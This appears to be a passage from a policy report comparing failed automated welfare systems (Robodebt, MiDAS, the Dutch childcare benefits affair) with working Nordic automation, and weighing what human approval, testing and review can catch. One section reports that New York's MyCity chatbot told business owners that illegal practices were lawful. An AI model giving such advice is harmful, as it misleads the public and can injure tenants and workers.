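Several faults combined in each case, and the word "algorithm" tends to hide the differences between them.

| Fault | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad rule | Averaged income counted as proof of a debt, contrary to law | Silence or a discrepancy could count as fraud | Full repayment for small shortfalls, which the courts accepted until 2019 |
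| Bad data | Annual income with no record of when people earned it | Wages spread over weeks without work | Citizenship used as a sign of risk |
| Reversed burden of proof | People had to find payslips up to five years old | People had to answer a questionnaire many never saw | Parents had to document every cost |
| Ignored warnings | Lawyers, staff and tribunal members | Less well documented | A legal adviser and the Ombudsman |

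An official who approves individual cases has the best chance of catching bad data, provided they can get better data. A phone call to the Australian student's employer would have shown that she left in December.

An official's approval does much less to stop a bad rule, because the official's job is to apply it. Norway had a scandal of this kind with hardly any automation. For years, its welfare agency wrongly required people on certain sickness-related benefits to stay in the country, although European law let them travel. Caseworkers applied the requirement, prosecutors charged people who broke it, and judges convicted dozens of them, sending some to prison. The official inquiry, *Blindsonen* ("The Blind Zone", 2020), found that every part of the system had overlooked the European rules.

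A reversed burden of proof is also hard for officials to notice, because the file shows "no reply" both for a person who never received the letter and for a person who has no answer to it. To tell them apart, officials would have to treat silence as a reason to find out more, and the agency would have to give them time to do so.

Officials who approve decisions can give warnings, though, because they see many cases and notice when the results make no sense. Some Australian officers did notice, but they could not stop the scheme. Their objections might have stopped it if, for instance, a set number of rejected debts had automatically suspended the rule until an independent lawyer reviewed it. A review of the first successful appeals could also have stopped the scheme, since nearly all the debts shared one flaw.

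The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. They included a consistent law on automation in government services, a clear path for people to seek review, published business rules that outside experts could examine, and a body to audit automated decisions. None would require an official to approve every decision. This seems right when the rule itself is unlawful, since one lawyer with access to the published rule and the power to stop it would have been more useful than many officials approving individual decisions.

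### New York's MyCity chatbot

An AI that only answers questions can also mislead people. New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website in October 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. In March 2024, the news organisation The Markup reported that the chatbot had told users that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city.

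The city added stronger warnings and left the chatbot online. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would shut it down.

Official approval could not have prevented these errors, because the city made no decision to approve. A landlord who followed the advice would have made the decision, and the tenant turned away might never have learned that a city website was the cause. There seems to be no count of how many people acted on the wrong answers, so we know that harm was possible but not how much occurred. Testing was the obvious protection, since journalists found the errors by asking ordinary questions about well-known local laws, and the city could have done the same before the launch. Today's models would probably get these questions right, but they still need to be tested on the rules that matter most.

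### Routine decisions in the Nordic countries

Nordic governments have automated large numbers of routine decisions for years without anything like Robodebt. Swedish parents do not have to apply for child benefit when a child is born in the country, because payments begin once the birth enters the population register. The rule is simple, the amount is fixed, and almost all recipients are glad to get the money.

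Income tax is more complicated but works in a similar way. Tax authorities in Sweden and Norway send taxpayers a return already filled in from reports by employers and banks, and taxpayers can correct it before the assessment. Norway treats a taxpayer who does nothing as accepting the return, so silence has consequences, as it did under Robodebt. The important difference is that the Norwegian figure is usually right, because it comes from records of what the person earned over the same year that the tax covers, whereas Robodebt used an annual figure to estimate fortnightly income.

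Since 2019, employers in Finland have had to report each wage payment to a national incomes register, normally within five days. A benefit office with access to such a register could see that the Australian student earned nothing in her 13 fortnights on benefit, so it would have no reason to average her income.

The Swedish National Audit Office examined three automated systems in a 2020 report: individual income tax, parental benefit and learner's driving permits. It concluded that automation had made the agencies more efficient and their decisions more uniform, but that the agencies did too little to control and follow up the automated decisions. Complaints would not make up for this, because parents who receive too much benefit rarely complain.

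In 2019, Finland's Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman found a different weakness in the tax administration's automated decisions. They lacked a proper legal basis, and it was unclear which officials were responsible for them. Even accurate decisions could have these faults, which legislation in 2023 was meant to fix.

The systems that worked share four features:

- **The rules are clear.** A child's birth or a year's wages usually determines the result, with little need for discretion.
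- **The registers are reliable.** They hold the fact that the rule depends on, and someone updates them soon after it changes.
- **Most outcomes are favourable or easy to reverse.** An agency can correct an overcharged tax bill with a refund, and most people can wait for one.
- **People can get mistakes corrected.** A Swedish taxpayer can generally ask the tax agency to reconsider an assessment for up to six years.

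Robodebt lacked all four. The law had a clear rule about fortnightly income, but the department replaced it with another. Its data lacked the necessary dates, the outcome was a debt, and people who appealed could not understand how the department had calculated it.

An automated system can fail without one of these features, even in a country with good registers and a Nordic constitution. Denmark shut down its automated debt-collection system, EFI, in 2015 after government lawyers found that it had collected some debts unlawfully. Debt collection is harder to automate than child benefit, because old debts expire under different rules, the records come from many agencies, and every mistake takes money from someone.

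With a register like Finland's, the calculation of Rosa's award would have all four features, but the decision about her brother would not.

### How far the cases generalise

These cases cannot show how often automated decisions fail, because inquiries mostly examine failures. An agency that pays the right amount for twenty years rarely attracts a Royal Commission. Suppose a country has 200 automated systems, of which 10 fail badly and 190 work. If inquiries examine eight of the failures and two of the successes, 80% of the investigated systems failed, compared with 5% of all systems. Harmful decisions by officials are under-reported too, because 500 unrelated mistakes don't prompt an inquiry.

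The successes are also less certain than they look. In 2017, an Ombudsman reported favourably on Robodebt, and a researcher collecting examples of automation that worked could reasonably have included it. The Swedish auditors' evidence is stronger because they also criticised the agencies whose efficiency they confirmed. But they mostly examined procedures, and did not re-decide a large random sample of cases from the original facts, which would be necessary to measure the error rate accurately.

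These cases also cannot show what would have happened under a different arrangement. The closest comparisons are the manual version of Robodebt and the two groups of findings in Michigan. In both, people who worked from the system's evidence made many of the same mistakes as the system.

Most of the failed systems were also much simpler than current AI. Robodebt needed little more than division, and the Dutch risk model dates from 2013. A current language model could read the student's letter about losing her job and point out that averaging did not fit her case. This would not help if the department had told it to average anyway, or if the letter never arrived. The Royal Commission expected more advanced systems to be riskier, partly because it would be harder to work out how they had gone wrong. A tribunal member could show with a calculator that a Robodebt was baseless, but could not check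 a language model's judgement about a brother's stay that way.
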